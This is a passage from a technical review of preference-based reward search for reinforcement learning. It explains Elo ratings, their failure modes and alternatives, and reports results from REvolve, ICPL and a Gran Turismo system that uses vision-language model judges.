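The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The factor 32, usually written K, limits how far a single comparison can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

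Two new policies each have an expected result of 0.5, so one win moves them to 1516 and 1484. Upsets change ratings more. A policy rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.36 against one rated 1600, so it gains 20.5 points if it wins and drops 11.5 if it loses.

Elo updates only transfer points between policies, so a pool of policies that all started at 1500 keeps an average of 1500, however well or badly they drive. This is why ratings from separate runs aren't comparable, and why REvolve's evaluators also judge new policies against old ones.

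Comparisons are easy for the judges and avoid the drifting scales that Takagi described in interactive evolution. "A drove better than B" remains true when later policies drive better, so the program can reuse all the old comparisons when it updates the ratings after each generation. The update takes only arithmetic, with no neural network to train.

### From rating gaps to win rates

The first formula also converts the gap between two ratings into an expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. These are some of the gaps from REvolve's final driving test, plus a larger one for scale:

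| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | Human driver against REvolve |
| 46 | 57% | REvolve against REvolve Auto |
| 76 | 61% | REvolve against Eureka with human feedback |
| 178 | 74% | REvolve against the expert-written reward |
| 400 | 91% | None in this test |

*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing the Elo gaps along with the ranking, because the ranking alone doesn't show whether first place was won by 11 points, which is close to a coin toss, or by 178 points, which is a clear preference.

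The percentages are predictions, though, and they can be far from the actual votes when there are few comparisons. If one of two newcomers wins all of their first five comparisons, their scores end up 134 points apart, and the formula predicts that the leader will win 68% of the time, although it has won every comparison so far.

### Strong preferences and split opinions

A gap between two policies' Elo ratings measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose ten evaluators all prefer a car that stays in its lane to one that hits a parked van, and ten others all prefer the slightly smoother of two careful drives. If the starting ratings are the same in both comparisons, both winners gain the same number of points. Consistent preferences often reflect big differences, because people agree about those more easily, but a small difference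 can also be obvious enough for everyone to agree.

This can be a serious problem when crashes are rare. Suppose one policy drives a little more smoothly than its rival in 95 videos out of 100 and crashes in the other five, while the rival never crashes. The first policy wins 95% of the comparisons and eventually leads by about 510 Elo points, even though hardly anyone would choose to ride in a car it controlled. A hand-written fitness measure can at least give a crash a large penalty.

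Ratings also hide disagreement. If five evaluators prefer a gentle drive and five prefer a brisk one, the two drives get about the same rating, as they would if nobody could tell them apart. More pairwise comparisons may not reveal the disagreement. Suppose half the evaluators rank three drives A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if the evaluators had no preferences and answered at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that identifying the mix of tastes in a group requires rankings of three or more options, not just pairwise comparisons. Full rankings of A, B and C would show that nobody puts B first.

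A comparison also leaves out the judge's reasons. One evaluator may prefer a drive because the car slowed down for a dog, another because the road was easier to see. REvolve's ticks pass some of these reasons to GPT-4 but don't change the rating.

### When one number per policy is enough

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out exactly when one rating per item can reproduce all the win rates. If p_AB is the chance that A beats B, then every set of three items must satisfy

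ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

This means that the odds must multiply. If judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C by only 3 to 1, the sum is 0.69 instead of 0, and no three ratings can match the sizes of all three majorities. The preferences still give a consistent order, since most judges favour A over B, B over C and A over C.

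The condition fails more badly when preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every judge is consistent:

| Evaluator | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Smoothness | A, B, C |
| Second | Speed | B, C, A |
| Third | Distance from other cars | C, A, B |

By two votes to one, this group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single person can produce a cycle too, if a different quality stands out in each pair of videos. With REvolve's settings and one comparison per pair, the ratings develop like this:

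| After this comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| A beats B | 1516 | 1484 | 1500 |
| B beats C | 1516 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

C leads only because it won the last contest. Nearly equal ratings summarise a cycle reasonably well, but they predict an even contest for every pair, even though each pair has a favourite.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that even when preferences contain no cycle, Elo can rank another policy above one that beats every rival. For example, if A beats both B and C 51% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and judges compare all the pairs equally often, B gets the highest rating because it wins 72% of its comparisons. Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure because A beats both B and C. It may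 not be one for a reward search, since B loses to A only narrowly and beats C far more often than A does.

Elo ratings can also depend on which pairs evaluators compare. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 3 to 1. If evaluators compare only A with B and B with C, A ends up 191 points above B, and B 191 above C. The ratings then predict that A will beat C 90% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. If evaluators compare only B with C and C with A, B comes first instead. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that whenever the win rates break Balduzzi's condition, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different final ratings, however many comparisons people make.

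A REvolve run has 112 policies and so 6,216 possible pairs. Its 1,400 comparisons cover fewer than a quarter of them, so the Elo scores could depend a lot on which pairs are compared.

### Order, newcomers and near-copies

Elo ratings give recent games more weight than old ones, which makes sense for chess players because they improve or decline. A trained policy doesn't change, so if policies A and B each win five of their ten comparisons, their ratings should be equal regardless of the order of the results. But if A's five wins come first, B finishes 50 points ahead, and if B's come first, A finishes 50 points ahead.

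*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by simulating 1,000 comparisons between language models and shuffling their order. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. With win rates near 50%, a single order often gave misleading ratings, and a larger K made this worse. In one case, model A beat model B 51% of the time and B beat model C 75%. With a K of 16, half of REvolve's value, one order rated B above A by 1481 to 1440, but the average over 100 orders put A ahead by 1460 to 1453. Close pairs like this become more common late in a reward search, when most of the surviving policies are fairly good.

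The order of comparisons matters much less for the overall ranking of a large set. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) compares Elo ratings of nearly 10,000 items with people's own ratings of them. The two agreed on about 78.8% of pairs, and ten random shuffles of the comparisons barely changed that figure. But that figure is an average over more than 45 million pairs, so many close pairs could swap places without affecting it. Such a swap can decide whether REvolve keeps or discards a reward function.

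In the same experiment, starting every item at 0, 1500 or 3000 made no difference. The starting value matters only when a new policy is added to others that already have ratings. Suppose the new policy is good enough for a rating of 1700, which means it would win 76% of its comparisons with policies rated 1500. On average, its rating will be only about 1570 after ten such comparisons and about 1630 after 25, which is the average number of comparisons per policy in a REvolve run.

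If the group's average is 1650, the search would probably reject this newcomer, even though it is better than most of the group. The same slow adjustment helps a poor newcomer, which starts at 1500 and needs many losses to fall to its proper level. An advantage is that a couple of lucky wins can't take a policy straight to the top.

Near-identical policies also distort Elo ratings. They are likely in REvolve because a mutation changes only one term of a reward function. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents in a cycle, where judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A 99% of the time. The three should have equal ratings. If a copy of C is added, B has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. When judges compare all the pairs equally often, the best-fitting ratings put B about 180 points above A, although A still beats B 99% of the time.

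Adding copies of an agent can distort the ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of B, the best-fitting ratings predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies, the prediction falls to 63%. The many close contests with B pull the ratings of A and C together, so A's advantage over C looks much smaller than it is.

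### Fitting all the comparisons at once

The simplest improvement is to use the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the comparisons together, so that the order of the comparisons has no effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, point out that each Elo update is a small step towards these ratings, based on a single comparison, and that such steps rarely converge.

Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from language models, switched to this method in late 2023, after collecting more than 130,000 votes. Before that, it had averaged the Elo ratings from 1,000 random orders of the votes. The new ratings were very similar, but their margins of error were more accurate, and wider for models with few votes. Such margins would be useful in a reward search, since the program could request more comparisons before discarding a new candidate.

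REvolve could make this change without asking its evaluators anything new. It would need to handle small samples, because a policy that has won all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite rating. A common remedy is to pull every rating slightly towards the average. This partly restores Elo's limit on how extreme a new policy's rating can be after only a few comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also account for differences between judges by multiplying the rating gap by a number estimated for each judge. A high number means the judge's votes closely follow the overall ranking, zero means they look random, and a negative number means they tend to go against it. In simulations with disruptive judges, this reduced the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding judges with very low numbers.

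Excluding an evaluator with a low score is sensible if that person clicks at random. But an evaluator who always prefers gentle driving, in a group that mostly prefers brisk driving, could score just as low. Excluding that person would make the group look more unanimous than it is.

### Ratings that can represent a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues' own answer to cycles is *multidimensional Elo*. In its simplest form, each policy has a rating r and two extra numbers, x and y:

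P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B))

The extra numbers are each policy's coordinates on a plane. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of 3 to 1, the three policies get equal ratings and their points are evenly spaced around a circle. With A at (1.13, 0) and B at (−0.56, 0.98), the extra part is 1.13 × 0.98 ≈ 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of beating B. The same calculation favours B over C and C over A.

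They tested the method on programs that play the board game Go, including two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. These three form a cycle:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

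Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the extended version gets them all right.

However, the extra numbers have to be estimated from the same comparisons, and a reward search has few of those. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) studied eight large collections of results, from chess and tennis to Arena's votes. All eight violated the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, but Elo or a close relative still predicted results better than the more flexible methods on every collection except the card game Hearthstone, which had more than 4,600 games for each type of deck. The paper's simulations suggest that the amount of data is the main reason. With few games per player, a simple model makes smaller errors because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

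The collection with the fewest games per player among those had about 39, while REvolve averaged 25 comparisons per policy. Multidimensional Elo would therefore probably make REvolve's scores less accurate.

It has other drawbacks. Lanctot and colleagues note that copies of a policy still distort it. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, proved that its main rating can put policies in the wrong order even when no cycle exists. Their alternative first compresses the differences between large and small winning margins, so that who wins matters more than by how much. Ordinary Elo then produces the right order whenever there is one, provided the win rate for every pair is known. If there is a cycle, predicting each match better still doesn't settle which policy a search should keep.

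### Treating the judges as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose using voting methods instead of Elo. Suppose five evaluators rank three drives, A, B and C. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, and A beats B by four to one. Elo rates A and C equally because each wins six of its ten votes, even though most evaluators prefer C to A.

Some voting methods always choose an option that beats every rival, if there is one. Others lack this property but have different strengths:

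| Method | Chooses an option that beats every rival | Unaffected by copies | If two groups of voters agree on a winner, so does the combined group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (counts pairs won) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs and Schulze (resolve cycles using the strength of the majorities) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

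No method that always names a definite winner can have both the first property and the third. *Maximal lotteries* have both by giving each option a probability. They choose the probabilities so that, on average, an option drawn at random gets at least as many votes as any rival. When A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. If a copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third, and A and B keep theirs.

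This could suit REvolve, which already draws parents at random. But a policy that beats all the others would get a probability of 100%, and the search would become as greedy as Eureka's. Lanctot and colleagues therefore remove the winners and repeat the calculation on the remaining options, which ranks the options in tiers. A search could draw some parents from the lower tiers.

Voting methods rely on the majority preference between pairs of policies, but evaluators in a REvolve run never compare most pairs, and a single vote would decide many of the others. A rating system can estimate a missing result from opponents that the two policies have in common.

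### What a reward model adds

The reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained on comparisons of short clips also use the Bradley–Terry formula, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives essentially the same condition for reward models that Balduzzi and colleagues found for ratings. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that judges will usually violate this condition if they pay closer attention to some pairs than to others.

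The scores can still be wrong when the condition is satisfied. If judges consistently favour a familiar format, the formula can fit their choices perfectly while ranking worse answers above better ones. Evaluators who watch from the same camera angle and all misjudge distance would likewise produce perfectly consistent ratings.

Some newer models can represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, much like multidimensional Elo. This avoids running the model on every pair of answers, which takes much more compute as the number of answers grows.

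The bigger difference between ratings and reward models is that an Elo rating applies only to the one trained policy that people watched, while a reward model can also score new behaviour. When Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's reward functions to train new policies in two unfamiliar settings, the old ratings didn't apply to those policies, and they scored the drives with the hand-written measure. A reward model could have scored every moment of those drives immediately, without new judges, but its scores might have been wrong because it wouldn't have been trained on what good driving looks like in those settings.

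Such errors become dangerous when an agent trains on the scores, because training reinforces whatever behaviour the model overrates, including behaviour no judge has seen. REvolve's agents don't train on the ratings. A policy that only looks good on video can still win comparisons, but it has to be trained on one of 112 reward functions, and that training doesn't directly optimise for what the judges miss.

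A compromise would be to train a model on the comparisons but use it only to score finished policies, as Akrour and colleagues did with their surrogate. The model could predict which new policies are worth showing to people, while the agents continued to train on GPT-4's programs. A mistake in the model could still promote a bad policy, but no agent would learn to exploit that mistake during training.

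### Are 1,400 comparisons a small number?

Hazra and colleagues argue that REvolve needs far less data than a reward model. Their main evidence is that I3D, a video-recognition model, learned from 650,000 clips, while REvolve uses 1,400 comparisons. But I3D learned to classify videos, not to predict which of two drives a person would prefer, so the size of its dataset is weak evidence of how many preferences a reward model needs.

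A reward model for driving could use the same short list of variables as GPT-4's reward functions instead of processing video. It would then be much smaller than a video-recognition network.

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are a better comparison. Their judges took three to five seconds per answer, so the total judging time is easy to estimate:

| Method and task | Comparisons | Judging time |
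|---|---|---|
| REvolve, one run | 1,400 | 23 to 31 hours of video |
| Reward model, one simulated robot task | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Reward model, one Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6 to 7.6 hours |

On the robot tasks, the reward model needed half as many comparisons as REvolve and a small fraction of the judges' time. On Atari, it used more comparisons but still took much less of the judges' time.

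The tasks differ too much for this to be conclusive. Driving through traffic is harder than most of the robot tasks, and a clip of one or two seconds might not show whether a driver plans ahead. REvolve also benefits a lot from GPT-4's general knowledge and from a task description that includes the target speed. Hazra and colleagues did not train a reward model on any of their three tasks. A direct test would be to train a reward model on the 1,400 comparisons from a driving search, use it to train an agent, and have new evaluators compare that agent's driving with that of REvolve's policy.

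They also claim that REvolve's reward functions are easier to interpret than a reward model, and so better suited to safety-critical uses such as driving. This is well founded, because anyone who reads the winning driving program can see that it penalises a parked car as heavily as a collision. To find this in a reward model, an inspector would have to think of comparing the two, feed in recordings of a parked car and a collision, and compare the scores.

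But the reward is readable because GPT-4 writes it as a program, not because human ratings serve as fitness scores. Eureka's programs are just as readable, although a formula selects them. A rating of 1575 is hard to interpret because it could reflect speed, smoothness or the absence of crashes in the videos that people happened to watch. The policy that controls the car is also hard to interpret, since it is a neural network whichever kind of reward trained it. Someone who reads the reward program can learn what the training encouraged, but must test the car to learn what it does when a pedestrian steps into the road.

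## ICPL, where people pick only the best and worst behaviour

REvolve needs a rating for every policy to decide which reward functions stay in its population. *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward search without ratings or a population. A person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst, and a language model uses those two choices to write six new reward functions. "In-context" means that the language model learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

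### One round and its comparisons

A search has five rounds. Reward writing and training work much as in Eureka, except that the language model replaces any of its six programs that don't run. After the person picks the best and worst behaviour, the next prompt includes the reward programs that produced them, labelled as a good and a bad example, with an instruction to build on the good one. The prompt also includes a Eureka-style summary of training and a list of how each round's winner differed from the previous winner.

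The other four reward functions drop out. After the last round, the person picks the best of the five winners.

To compare the effort with that of other methods, Yu and colleagues count each choice as a series of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 in five rounds, and the final choice adds four. With K videos per round and N rounds, the formula is

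comparisons = (K − 1) × 2 × N − 1 = (6 − 1) × 2 × 5 − 1 = 49

The two choices in each round settle nine pairwise comparisons, since the best video ranks above the other five and the worst ranks below the remaining four. They don't show how the middle four rank or how large any of the differences are. If all six policies are terrible, the least terrible one still becomes the good example.

The person's standards can rise from round to round without causing trouble, because the search never compares a judgement from an early round with one from a late round. However, the search builds on each round's winner even if it is worse than the previous winner.

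### Results with a simulated judge

Yu and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that picked the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores. The language model, GPT-4, received the program's picks but not the scores. They ran these tests on the nine mixed-robot tasks from the Eureka experiments.

The main competitors were PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, three reward-model methods in the style of Christiano and colleagues. Eureka also took part, with six working reward functions per round instead of its usual 16. A further test had GPT-4 write 30 reward functions without any feedback. Higher scores are better:

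| Task | Best reward model, 49 comparisons | Best reward model, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4 without feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons | Eureka, given the task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hovering | −0.90 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Robot dog following commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| "Ant" running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
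| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turning an object, five-fingered ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| Turning an object, four-fingered AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

On the other two tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method got the same score.

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces the human effort of preference learning by a factor of at least 30. The table supports this as a practical claim, since the reward models still did worse with 15,000 comparisons, about 300 times as many as ICPL used. But most of ICPL's advantage comes from GPT-4 rather than from the judge's choices. A new reward model starts with no information about hands or objects, while GPT-4 can use the task description and was trained on a great deal of code. Without any feedback, GPT-4 already beat the reward models in the table on all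 seven tasks. On the ShadowHand, its lead over the best reward model without feedback was about 70% of ICPL's full lead.

The scoring also favours methods that make many attempts. Each score is the best of five runs. An ICPL run trains 30 policies and counts only the best, so its score is the best of 150 policies, while a reward-model run produces a single agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that the main score reflects the strongest candidate, and report that ICPL also leads when they average over the rounds.

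### What the choices add

The comparison with GPT-4 working without feedback is the fairest test of the judge's choices, because both methods generate 30 reward functions. ICPL scored higher on six of the seven tasks and tied on the seventh, the cabinet. Its lead was 29% for the ant and 40% for the ShadowHand, but only 5% for the AllegroHand.

ICPL adds a modest amount of judging. Finding the best of 30 policies takes 29 comparisons, even if GPT-4 receives no feedback from them. ICPL also uses 29 to find the best policy in each of its five rounds and then the best of those five. It uses another 20 to find the worst policy in each round.

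It isn't clear that those 20 comparisons are worth making. Yu and colleagues tested a version of ICPL without the history of earlier winners, then removed the bad example as well. Removing the bad example raised the score on four of the seven harder tasks and lowered it on three. The largest drop was on the cabinet task, from 1.00 to 0.51, but results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. A search that asked only for the best video would need 29 comparisons and might do about as well.

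Neither ICPL nor Eureka was consistently better, even though only Eureka's prompts include the fitness score. This suggests that knowing which policy was best, and how the terms of its reward changed during training, is enough to revise a reward function. The chicken-and-egg problem remains, because the simulated judge used the benchmark's fitness measure to make its choices.

### Five volunteers and five tasks

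Yu and colleagues recruited five volunteers to judge five of the tasks, all of them new to such work. They left out the pole, the ball and the cabinet, which GPT-4 had solved without feedback, and the robot dog. There were five searches per task, and each search took two to three days because the volunteers had to wait several hours for every new set of videos. The table gives the best score of the five searches, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the five differed, in brackets:

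| Task | GPT-4 without feedback | ICPL, simulated judge | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hovering | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
| "Ant" running | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

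The volunteers did worse than the simulated judge on every task except the quadcopter, where the two were practically equal. This is unsurprising, since the simulated judge chose by the same measure later used to grade the results. The volunteers were also scored more strictly, on the policy they picked at the end of a search, while the other two columns use whichever policy scored highest.

Yu and colleagues report that the volunteers' searches beat GPT-4 without feedback on three of five tasks, although their table shows a higher score on all five. They probably discounted the humanoid and the AllegroHand, where the gains were only about 1%. The other gains were 55% for the quadcopter, 19% for the ant and 13% for the ShadowHand. The quadcopter's gain amounts to hovering about 0.02 units closer to the target. All five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the searches without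 feedback, so the best scores alone are weak evidence that the volunteers helped.

The standard deviations are more encouraging. If the results of five searches follow a bell curve, the best will typically be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. For the ant, this suggests an average of about 6.6 without feedback and 10.7 with volunteers, a much bigger gap than between the best scores. People may therefore help mainly by preventing bad searches. However, the volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the simulated experiments used an older version of GPT-4, so the newer model may explain part of the difference.

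### A wrong choice that did little harm

In the first round of one humanoid search, the volunteer could tell from video which policies were slower, but not which was fastest. The six policies had benchmark scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer didn't know. The volunteer ruled out the two slowest, which were mostly spinning on the spot, and correctly judged two others to be slower than the remaining pair. Those last two humanoids were running in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52 instead of the one that scored 5.94.

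The search recovered quickly. The winners of the five rounds scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. In the fourth round the volunteer again missed the fastest policy, which had scored 6.81, but chose one that was close behind. Judges are most likely to make mistakes between policies with similar scores, but these mistakes matter least, as long as the judge can reject the really bad policies.

The program that the volunteer chose in the first round has terms with the wrong sign, as REvolve's winning program for the door did. Three of them are meant to penalise high force, extreme joint angles and large movements. The program calculates each as e^(−amount), which is largest when the amount is small, and then subtracts it, so the agent is penalised most when it moves gently. These terms stayed in for all five rounds but did little harm. In the first program they could subtract at most 0.03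 points in total, while running at 4.5 metres per second earned about 89.

### Teaching a humanoid to jump

Yu and colleagues also asked for a humanoid that would "jump like a real human", a task with no benchmark score. A formula can easily measure height, but most of the humanoids that got off the ground jumped oddly. They raised one leg to lift their centre of mass, pushed off with the other, and then lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer.

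A height measure would have favoured this leg-lift, but in the first round of one search the volunteer chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds (one more than usual), the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped, much as a person does.

For comparison, GPT-4 wrote 180 reward functions for the jump without feedback, and a volunteer picked the best result. Another 20 people watched this jump and the one from ICPL in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If viewers had no preference, a split this uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time. But the vote covered only one pair of videos, so it can't show how often a search would succeed. It also left out the most relevant comparison, an ICPL search in which choices are made by measured height. Yu and colleagues say leg-lifts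 improved little in later rounds, but such a search would have tested this directly.

The reward program for the jump reveals little about what the volunteer wanted. Its four terms reward upward movement, staying over the same spot, low force on the feet, and keeping the knees and ankles near their neutral position. None directly rewards using both legs together. By the fifth round, the term for the knees and ankles was worth one point in the neutral position but less than 0.01 points when the joints were, on average, about six degrees away from it. If anything, this term discouraged the bending that made the jump look human.

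### Judging promise as well as achievement

In a reward search, the judge must choose which policy to keep at the end and which reward function to revise next. A fitness measure such as height gives one number for both choices, but the best policy so far may not come from the best reward function to revise. The leg-lift had left the ground but was hard to improve. The two-legged attempt had much more room to develop, although it had achieved nothing measurable. The volunteer could recognise this because people know what a jump looks like before the feet leave the ground.

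Research on people who train agents step by step has found something similar. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models a trainer's feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour. If an agent usually scores 10 points from some position and an action there would score 12, the advantage is 2 and the trainer praises the action. Once the agent regularly scores 12, the same action has an advantage of 0 and the trainer stops praising it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) likewise describes trainers as responding positively when a decision improves on the agent's recent ones.

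Feedback that rewards improvement would make a poor fitness score, because the number given to a behaviour depends on when the agent shows it. ICPL avoids this problem by asking people only to choose between behaviours from the same round. The volunteer's choice also went beyond rewarding improvement. The two-legged attempt was no better than the others at getting off the ground, and the volunteer chose it on a guess about how later revisions could develop it.

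Such guesses can be wrong. A policy that looks promising may lead nowhere, and the language model may revise its program in an unhelpful direction. The judge also needs to be shown a promising policy. If all six humanoids in the first round had lifted one leg, the volunteer would have had nothing better to choose. Yu and colleagues report that results depend on how varied the first reward functions are, and ICPL relies on the language model for that variety.

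### The robot dog that nobody could judge

The robot dog poses the opposite problem to the jump. Its task is to follow random commands to move or turn at a certain speed. The fitness measure is simple, since it only subtracts the dog's errors in speed and turning, and the simulated judge used it without difficulty. But a person watching the dog trot smoothly forwards can't tell whether it was commanded to do that or to turn left. Yu and colleagues therefore left the task out of the human trials.

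An on-screen arrow showing the current command might have been enough to include it. For the two robot hands, the video did show the target position next to the object, and a new target appeared whenever the hand reached the old one. Volunteers couldn't measure angles by eye, but they could judge a hand by how often the target changed. Even with an arrow, small errors in the dog's speed would have been hard to see, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports similar trouble with force and speed on other tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest combining human choices with a formula for the measurable part of a task.

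### Choosing a gait without retraining

The wait between rounds is long because ICPL trains six new policies each time. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) avoids this by training a single policy in advance. The policy lets a small four-legged robot walk with any combination of five settings, which control its speed, the tilt of its body and how strongly it favours each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding). A user asks for a mood such as "playful", GPT-4 proposes four combinations, and the user ranks the resulting walks. The program then uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the settings that best explain the ranking, and the robot can use them immediately.

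In one study, five people each asked for two moods of their own and rated the results from 1 to 7. The whole study took about 20 minutes:

| How the program chose the settings | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, after further written comments from the user | 4.2 |
| The user's ranking of four random walks | 4.0 |
| The user's ranking of four walks proposed by GPT-4 | 5.5 |

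Combining GPT-4's knowledge with the user's ranking worked much better than using either alone. Written comments helped less than a ranking, perhaps because most people can see which gait looks playful but don't know a trot from a pace. Users preferred the combined method in about 77% of comparisons. In a separate study, 11 people who only watched videos preferred it about 76% of the time.

Clark and colleagues' method is fast, but the user can only choose among walks that the robot has already learned. ICPL can search for a new movement, such as the two-legged jump, because every round trains new policies under new rewards. Clark and colleagues also get more comparisons from each ranking by assuming that any short piece of a preferred walk is better than any short piece of a less preferred one. That is reasonable for a steady trot but not for a jump, which begins with a crouch that looks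 nothing like jumping.

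## Gran Turismo racing and vision-language models as judges

ICPL's volunteers had only six videos to watch per round, but every reward function added to a search trains another policy that somebody has to judge. A system from Sony AI for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 hands most of this work to a *vision-language model* (VLM), an AI model that takes images as well as text. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, argue that if people have to judge every policy, there is little point in automating the search. (Michel Ma, who led this work, is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.)

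A model judge saves more time when a search is large or when many searches run at once. Five policies require ten pairwise comparisons, while 100 require 4,950. A person can avoid most of those comparisons by watching each video once and ranking them, but at three minutes per video, 100 policies still take five hours. The Gran Turismo search trains only five policies per round, which is 15 minutes of video, and the training takes about two days, so a human judge would hardly have slowed down a single run.

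### One round of the racing search

The baseline was GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward function over time. The function has eight terms, including one meant to identify which driver caused a collision. The new system started from a one-sentence request for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the request vague to avoid suggesting what a good reward function should contain.

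A run has four rounds, each with these steps:

1. **Write.** GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. It receives the names and descriptions of the game's variables, but not the game's code.
2. **Filter.** The program keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements.
3. **Train.** Each of the five trains a policy for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training time.
4. **Judge.** GPT-4.1, the VLM judge, picks the better policy in each of the ten possible pairs.
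5. **Rank.** The Bradley–Terry model turns these ten results into scores, and the policy with the highest score wins.
6. **Comment.** A person watches the winner and describes what it does well or badly. GPT-4o receives these comments in the next round, along with the winning program and its training statistics.

At the end, the last winning reward function trains new policies for the full length of time.

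A race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too long for the judge to process at once. The program therefore uses only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips. For each clip, GPT-4.1 receives ten frames per second from both cars and the game's data for every frame, then describes and compares the two cars' behaviour. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must choose the better driver, with no ties allowed.

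### Ten runs against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had GPT-4o write a single reward function per round and kept the human comments, much like an earlier system called Text2Reward. The other kept the search and the VLM judge but replaced the person's comments with text from a model. Each version had ten runs:

| | Full system | One reward function per round, human comments | Full search, model's comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
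|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs that beat GT Sophy's average finishing place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Average distance to the leading car, best agent | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

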